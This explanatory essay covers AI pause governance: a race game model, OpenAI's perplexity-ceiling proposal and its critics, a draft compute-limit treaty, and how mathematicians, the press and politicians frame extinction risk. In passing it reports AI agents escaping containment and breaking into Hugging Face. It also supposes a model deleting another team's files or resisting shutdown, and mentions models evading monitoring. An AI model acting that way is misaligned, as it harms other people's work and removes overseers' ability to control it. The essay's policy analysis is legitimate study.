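When C is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although both would have got 0.50 by pausing. When C is 5, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable. When C is 10, pausing is best even if the rival races. Mutual restraint becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6, and above about 8.9 racing is never the better choice.

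Between those two values, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. With C at 5, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 20 per cent likely to do the same. With C at 2, that threshold rises to 79 per cent. Inspections therefore matter most to governments that are only moderately afraid of losing control.

Restraint is easier if the loser keeps part of the prize. If that share is 30 per cent, mutual restraint is stable once C passes about 0.8. Restraint is harder for a country that is behind. If the leader would win nine times in ten when both countries make the same choice, it would pause once C passed about 1, even if its rival raced. The country behind would keep racing until C reached about 3.7.

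The model also assumes that pausing makes superintelligence completely safe and that one of the states eventually gets it. A permanent ban would give neither state the prize, so mutual restraint would be worth 0 instead of 0.50 and would be stable only if C were above about 5.7. Under a ban, a state whose rival raced anyway would never gain by stopping, since it would face the same 15 per cent risk with no chance of winning. A temporary pause is therefore easier to agree on than a permanent ban.

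Governments act on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the national AI safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of concern, but only weak evidence that the US or Chinese government thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

So far the two governments have agreed on very little. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved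 in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. The United States had announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after an earlier summit in September. None of these announcements limits what either country may train, though a working incident channel could build some of the trust that the model requires.

### How perplexity works

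Even governments willing to halt would need to know when a model had reached an agreed limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The measure applies to the base model, which is the model after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how log-perplexity is calculated from the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between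 about 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki's published figures are log-perplexities, though people often call them perplexities. A perplexity of 0.76 is impossible, because even a perfect predictor scores 1. The table converts the levels that Huxiu reports.

| Point on OpenAI's curve | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
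| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appear | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% |
| Solutions to open mathematical problems arrive one after another | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These small differences multiply over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times (e^15) the probability that GPT-4 gave it.

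OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer pace, compared with almost three years at the older one. Labs that wanted a limit at 0.70 would therefore have little time to agree on it.

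Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger lies, even if every lab could measure it perfectly.

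Comparing labs also takes care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to 912. The one that divides the passage into 1,200 tokens scores 0.76, and the one that divides it into 1,500 scores 0.61. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy.

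### OpenAI's ceiling

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. They would then set the next limit.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the broader case on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They want limits even on aligned AI because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared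 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make that commitment, but they named no level and no date. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of OpenAI's current obligations, because the and commitment doesn't require the company to do anything now. Pachocki's version would bind the company more, because a number and a milestone would let outsiders see whether it had kept its word.

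Anthropic made smaller but more definite commitments the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" and delayed the pre-training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

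### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on this one.

Perplexity does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's overall scale of ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same log-perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

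Labs could also cheat easily by worsening a model's log-perplexity without weakening the model. For example, a lab could multiply every probability by 0.9 and spread the remainder over nonsense tokens. That would raise log-perplexity from 0.70 to about 0.81, and anyone could recover the original model by excluding the nonsense tokens.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pre-training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is the most serious of the three, because it means a ceiling could make AI more dangerous at a given level of ability. Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds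 up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much progress a ceiling would miss. Among 19 downloadable reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year with the perplexity of their base models held fixed. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. If frontier labs followed the same pattern, a ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the speed remaining is 35 to 75 per cent of the original. The real effect would probably be smaller, since labs that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

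The AI Futures Project still favours a ceiling. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that auditors would notice crude cheating and that labs could improve the standard over time. But they think existing base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn of an overhang of unused methods, which a thief or a lab that broke the agreement could use to advance very quickly. Pachocki's proposal leaves open who would judge whether a lab had complied, and Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to do it.

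Perplexity looks more useful as a warning than as a legal limit. If developers reported it honestly, everyone could see from a sudden fall that a much stronger base model was on the way. A legal limit would give every lab a reason to make the number less informative.

### The draft international agreement

Governments could instead limit what goes into training. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, published a detailed plan for doing so, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The plan proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. The two would be the first members of the executive council that runs the agreement.

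The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough that they would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement makes exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

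To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors at these facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first this would require people on site, though Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually do much of the checking.

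The cap of 16 chips is low enough to greatly slow anyone trying to reach 10^24 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about five years. Doing it in a month would take about 1,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

The coalition would also ban research that advances general AI or makes cheating easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to interview. Governments could also protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest banned research.

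Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. A country or company that worked towards superintelligence would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues cite past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

This would work much better against a small country than against either of the founders. If China or the United States found that the other had a secret project, it could hardly force a nuclear-armed rival to stop, and its most credible threat would be to start racing again. Roussel and colleagues' model can't show whether that threat would deter cheating, because each state in it chooses only once and can't respond to what the other does.

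### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need one 27th as many, or about 3.7 × 10^22, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in about ten weeks instead of five years. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be able to train it, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could.

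That is why they want to restrict research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. A single discovery could also equal years of ordinary progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years' worth.

Governments have less room for error in setting a compute limit than many people assume. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. A government that set its limit at 10^26 because it assumed the best models needed more would already have missed most of these models. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train this year would take 10^24 in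 about two years.

A limit on perplexity would catch better pre-training methods, since perplexity measures their result. A limit on computation would also cover reinforcement learning, and inspectors could check it by counting chips. Each limit covers part of what the other misses, but neither would stop a lab from finding a much more efficient way to do reinforcement learning. Only the restrictions on research would do that, and they are the hardest part of the agreement to verify because researchers can come up with ideas without using chips.

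### Downloaded models and copied answers

If the best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, a halt would begin with near-frontier AI already on computers around the world. No government could recall every copy. The draft agreement mainly restricts training, and Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that this works only if the halt comes before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model could do serious harm or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control who runs it, which would take far more intrusive monitoring. AI now does a growing share of the labs' research, so it may soon be too late for restrictions on training to be enough.

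Small gaps between developers also make a long halt by one country alone pointless. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years.

A developer can catch up faster through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training an existing model with 30 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of a rival's answers would take about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, well below the level at which monitoring begins. Inspectors could close this loophole by also counting the operations used to train the original model, but they would have to know which model it was.

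Distillation is less of a threat to a worldwide halt than to a race, though. A student model can approach its teacher's level, but if nobody trains a better teacher, copying won't produce a model far beyond the best existing one. It would mostly spread present abilities to more people, including some the agreement was meant to keep from having them.

### What the drafters would give up

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI that developers would otherwise have built, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. Inspections could leak industrial and military secrets, and the AI industry and financial markets would lose money.

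A system for tracking chips and questioning researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of superintelligence with between one and ten people. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but if it is fifty years away, people would live under the monitoring for decades to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened.

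The proposed agreement would also let countries keep their chips, so that people could go on using existing AI. A country that left the agreement could therefore start a large training run almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay that by a decade or more, but it would also take away most of today's AI services, and far fewer governments would sign.

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist, so they proposed building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between governments. The early stages would be a small burden even if superintelligence turned out to be far away, and locating the world's AI chips will get harder as companies install more of them.

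## How do mathematicians, the press and politicians present the danger?

Governments will track chips or accept limits on AI only if ministers and voters believe the danger is real. Few of them can judge a proof or a training run, so they depend on what mathematicians, journalists and other politicians tell them.

### Three statements by mathematicians

Mathematicians issued three collective statements about AI between June and September 2026, and only the last was mainly about a danger to humanity. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the first, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) published. Five days later, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, wrote to its president in an *Open Letter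 to Paul Nurse*.

| Statement | Main worry | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration, 2 June | Companies using mathematics to promote AI | Governments should not "believe the hype" |
| Fields medallists, 11 September | People losing their understanding of mathematics and other intellectual work | Companies, mathematicians and society should act urgently |
| Royal Society fellows, 16 September | The pace of AI and what it means for humanity | The society should declare an emergency |

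More than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). They warned that AI could produce plausible but wrong proofs, and objected to using mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning. Their doubts about AI's mathematical ability soon looked outdated. Their objection about general reasoning has held up better, because practice at mathematics does little to improve some other kinds of reasoning.

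OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture two weeks before the declaration, along with comments from nine distinguished mathematicians. Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* complains that the announcement affected how the press covered the declaration, but concedes that nobody can know what the coverage would have been without it.

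The medallists use "misalignment" to mean a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. Companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians have valued them because solving one was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other people then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers will disrupt this process. They see a link to "broader alignment issues" in society but don't mention extinction. They assume that people are in charge, and expect the outcome to depend largely on decisions by "the humans in control of this new technology".

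More than 7,000 people signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). One of the responses is from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen points out that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups either, since the proof fills thousands of pages. But that work took decades, and many people came to understand parts of it along the way, whereas an AI proof can arrive before anyone understands any of it.

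Timothy Gowers agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects mainly to the claim that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding. He says that some mathematicians, himself included, seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he does not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. He also feared a bitter split among mathematicians. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him early and free access to models but had never paid him. AI's success had in fact removed one of the main reasons for his own group's research on automated proof.

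None of these reasons concerns whether AI is dangerous. Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research partly because he feared AI could kill everyone, didn't sign either. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how many mathematicians fear extinction.

The day after the medallists' declaration, the Russian news agency РИА Новости reported it under the headline *Ведущие математики мира написали открытое письмо об опасности ИИ* (2026) ("The world's leading mathematicians have written an open letter about the danger of AI"). The article explained that the danger was to mathematics, but anyone who read only the headline could have thought that 25 Fields medallists were warning of catastrophe.

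### What can mathematicians testify to?

In their letter on existential risk from AI, the Royal Society fellows expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and stated that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, notes that people often dismiss such warnings as hype or self-interest from the companies, and argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing (Green 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). Terence Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

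Almost 200 researchers had signed within a day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Коваленко (2026), in *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, reports that they wanted the society to use its authority to convey this assessment to the government and the media. On 29 October the Royal Society hosted a conference on mathematics and AI, which about 300 people attended in person and another 700 online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, wonders whether a conference was the response the fellows wanted.

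The fellows' main evidence was that in three months the leading models had gone from the level of a strong student to solving open questions at the forefront of research. Mathematicians are well placed to judge this because they know how hard the problems were, often from having tried to solve them, and can recognise a new idea in a solution. They have also failed to forecast some advances. Tao guessed 2050 for a proof that arrived in 2026, so governments shouldn't count on experts to give them much notice of the next advance.

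Mathematical expertise is much less useful for predicting how AI will behave. A number theorist who checked every line of the Riemann proof would not learn whether Claude would delete another team's files to finish a job, or let people switch it off. The records of the Hugging Face attack are better evidence, and mathematicians have no special advantage in reading them. Gowers says he is not an expert on extinction risk, though he agrees with Tsimerman that mathematicians' training suits them to study it. Tsimerman admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, at least in the short term.

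The fellows' independent judgement therefore supports only part of their case. Luckhurst reports that they wrote after people in the AI industry had warned of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade. The fellows could confirm the speed of AI progress from their own experience, but they had no comparable way to check the 10 per cent estimate. It is still reasonable to worry about the speed, as Green does, because fast progress leaves less time to learn how each new system behaves.

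Mathematicians with no money in AI can also have something at stake. Tsimerman said he left research because of the danger from AI and the poor prospects for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Tao said he was on a "war footing" over the future of his field, in an interview for Bumiller (2026), *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’*. Braverman describes researchers as both fascinated and uneasy, when a major advance would normally just excite them. People who have just seen their life's work lose much of its purpose may find it easier to believe in a wider catastrophe. They may still be right, but this is a reason to examine their argument as well as their financial interests.

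### Should sceptics have changed their minds?

Scott Aaronson thinks events have already met the test that sceptics set. He recalls that twenty years ago most computer scientists found it wildly implausible that AI would take over the world without warning. They said "the time to panic" would be when signs appeared, such as AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems.

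Both signs appeared in 2026, so Aaronson calls his alarm the sceptical position of 2006, honestly updated. He jokes that believing in the danger after Navier–Stokes takes about as much faith as accepting Jesus after he has returned to earth. He allows "no backsies" and compares asking for a further sign to a shell game.

He is right that people should respond when a sign they named in advance appears. How much they should respond depends on how much likelier the sign was if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a sceptic in 2006 gave an AI takeover a 5 per cent chance and thought AI was ten times as likely to solve a Millennium Problem in a world heading for takeover as in any other. A solution should raise the sceptic's estimate to about 34 per cent. If the sceptic has since learned that mathematics is unusually easy to train on, and now thinks the sign was only twice as likely, the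 estimate should rise to about 10 per cent. A sceptic can therefore honestly give the sign less weight than before, but needs a reason for doing so and can't stay at 5 per cent.

People have chosen bad signs of general intelligence before. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Once people knew how the machine worked, it made sense to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence.

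Of Aaronson's two signs, the proofs are evidence of ability, and the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of what agents do with it. A sceptic with good reasons to discount the theorems would still have to explain the break-in. Aaronson's list comes from memory, and although he believes that even his most conservative colleagues would have endorsed it, they might remember it differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives it some support by recalling that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign.

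The astrophysicist Adam Frank resists the conclusion in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026). He calls the results an achievement, "full stop", but points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. This is a good reply to the claim that the proofs show AI can do science without people. It is less reassuring about control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face also got their task from people.

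### How the press links theorems to doom

On the day of the medallists' declaration, the Wall Street Journal published a column by Ben Cohen called *AI Is Powerful Enough to Crack Our Hardest Math Problems—and Kill Us All*. According to the summary in 新智元's *AI能解千禧难题，也能杀死人类？* (2026), Cohen admitted he didn't understand the Navier–Stokes equations, but thought anyone could see without mathematics that AI progress was speeding up and that this was frightening. Acceleration is a reason for fear, but it doesn't explain how a system that solves equations would come to kill anyone. The headline also pairs a computer-checked result with a danger that people can only estimate.

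新智元 asks why a mathematical breakthrough should come with a doomsday warning. Part of its answer is that machines now produce knowledge faster than people can confirm, credit and absorb it. This mechanism leads more naturally to people gradually handing over decisions they no longer understand than to AI killing everyone.

Alexandr Wang's warning in November did give the automation of AI research as a step between proof and danger. Fortune and Newsweek quoted enough of his post for readers to follow the argument, although Wang didn't explain why the resulting superintelligence would act against people. Euronews' *We should not be okay with a handover of society to AI* (2026) also had an alternative headline for sharing online, "Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta". Someone who saw only that headline would learn that the proof led to a warning, but not why.

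Other headlines used the language of catastrophe for harm to mathematics as a profession. Prompted by OpenAI's October release, Barker (2026) asked in *Mathspocalypse now* whether AI had made maths pointless. Howlett's feature *The summer AI ate math* also circulated as "Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse". The "existential threat" in Luckhurst's headline is to mathematics, whereas the "existential risk" in Green's is to humanity. These headlines are reasonable for their articles, but people who skim them could easily mistake a story about careers and credit for one about extinction.

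### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The warning that reached the most people was not about mathematics. On 8 September, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Jacob Coxon said on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

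Coxon outlined a mechanism in which a company would use reinforcement learning to train a superintelligence without rigorously understanding its mind, but he did not set out the steps from there to everyone's death. Forlini thinks the post spread so far partly because the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong, and partly because they were already anxious about data centres and jobs. But the post and the proof came out on the same day, so many people will have heard about both at once, and the Wall Street Journal's headline three days later linked the two subjects.

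Forlini complained that the post was vague and offered no proof. Coxon named no project that could be shut down and released no emails or other evidence of negligence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. The lack of evidence is a fair objection to his claim that neither company is acting responsibly, which internal documents could help to settle. It matters less for his main claim, because nobody disputes that the labs are trying to build superintelligence, and leaked emails could not show whether it would kill people.

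He gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company was due to go public, so it is hard to argue that he was promoting its products.

### Is extinction the industry's own story?

The science writer Philip Ball criticises such warnings more broadly in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October), arguing that the AI industry itself imposed the idea that AI could destroy humanity. He says companies present their founders as geniuses whose creations most people cannot understand, and imply that this is why the creations are so dangerous. The press then assumes that the people who make the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god."

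Ball is right about the deference. In August an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) quoted lab employees who had signed the letter on pacing AI development, called their comments sobering assessments from "those closest to the action", and urged readers to heed them. Those employees are well placed to report what their models can do and how their companies behave, but that doesn't enable them to measure the probability of human extinction. An interviewer could reasonably have asked Hinton how anyone arrives at 10 per cent and not 1 or 50.

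The claim that the AI labs invented the story is weaker. They spread it and may profit from it, but I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Ball mentions, came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Warnings also come from people who gain nothing from the industry's success. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, Coxon gave up his shares, and the Royal Society fellows have no significant ties to AI companies. Ball could correctly answer that Hinton and Coxon learned to think about AI inside the industry, and that the fellows had no estimate of their own. But if these were reasons to dismiss a warning, no warning could ever count, because people outside the industry have to rely on those inside it.

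The AI industry also has commercial reasons both to stress the danger and to play it down. A frightening product may impress investors, but a halt would cost the industry a lot of money. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, opposes a coordinated pause. If financial interest discredits the warnings, it also discredits reassurances like his.

Ball thinks the real counter-argument concerns how the industry frames the danger rather than probabilities. Better framing might draw more attention to the harms AI already does and let people outside the industry help set the terms of debate. But an argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct. Neither Ball's account of this argument's origins nor Hinton's reputation shows whether it is. To judge that, people have to examine the steps by which AI's abilities would lead to loss of control.

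### Politicians

Coxon's resignation had more visible political effects than any theorem that month. Gioino (2026) reports in *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* that lawmakers in Washington began to discuss stronger federal oversight after the resignation. Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing down was also a response to the resignation.

On 17 September King Charles told AI executives in Scotland that people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". His warning resembles Coxon's, but the "existential dangers" he described came from AI "falling into the wrong hands", not from AI that obeys nobody. Stricter limits on who may use a model might stop a terrorist, but they would do little about a model with bad goals of its own.

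President Trump changed his tone more than his policy. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

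Within about two months, Trump went from denying the danger to accepting that some of it needed managing, but he did not support a halt. The condition about China makes American restraint depend on what a rival does, much as in the two-state model of an AI race. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari favoured limits on superintelligence before the Riemann proof, and a dramatic result can give politicians an opportunity to propose a policy without adding much to the case for it.

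### What the polls measure

Polls in the autumn showed that Americans were uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll of US adults published on 8 October, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

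Neither poll result shows support for a halt. People might think AI is moving too fast because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-hundred chance could be "somewhat concerned", and people who agree with the words "could threaten" may think the danger is possible but unlikely. Pollsters could better measure support for the proposals by describing a specific ban and what people would give up, then asking whether they still wanted it.

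People don't seem to need to be impressed by AI's intellectual feats to fear it. In Anthropic's August surveys, only 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 per cent of the company's staff who responded. If the same people had answered both that survey and Quinnipiac's, at least a third would have been worried about human survival without expecting such a discovery by 2030. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys had different samples and dates, and some famous proofs appeared between them. But it fits Forlini's view that a break-in and worries about jobs did more than mathematics to make people listen to Coxon.

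In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested how headlines affect people's fears about AI, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. This is evidence against the common complaint that doomsday stories distract people from the damage AI already does. It also suggests that a headline like the Wall Street Journal's can raise fear of extinction whether or not the article explains how a theorem would lead to it.
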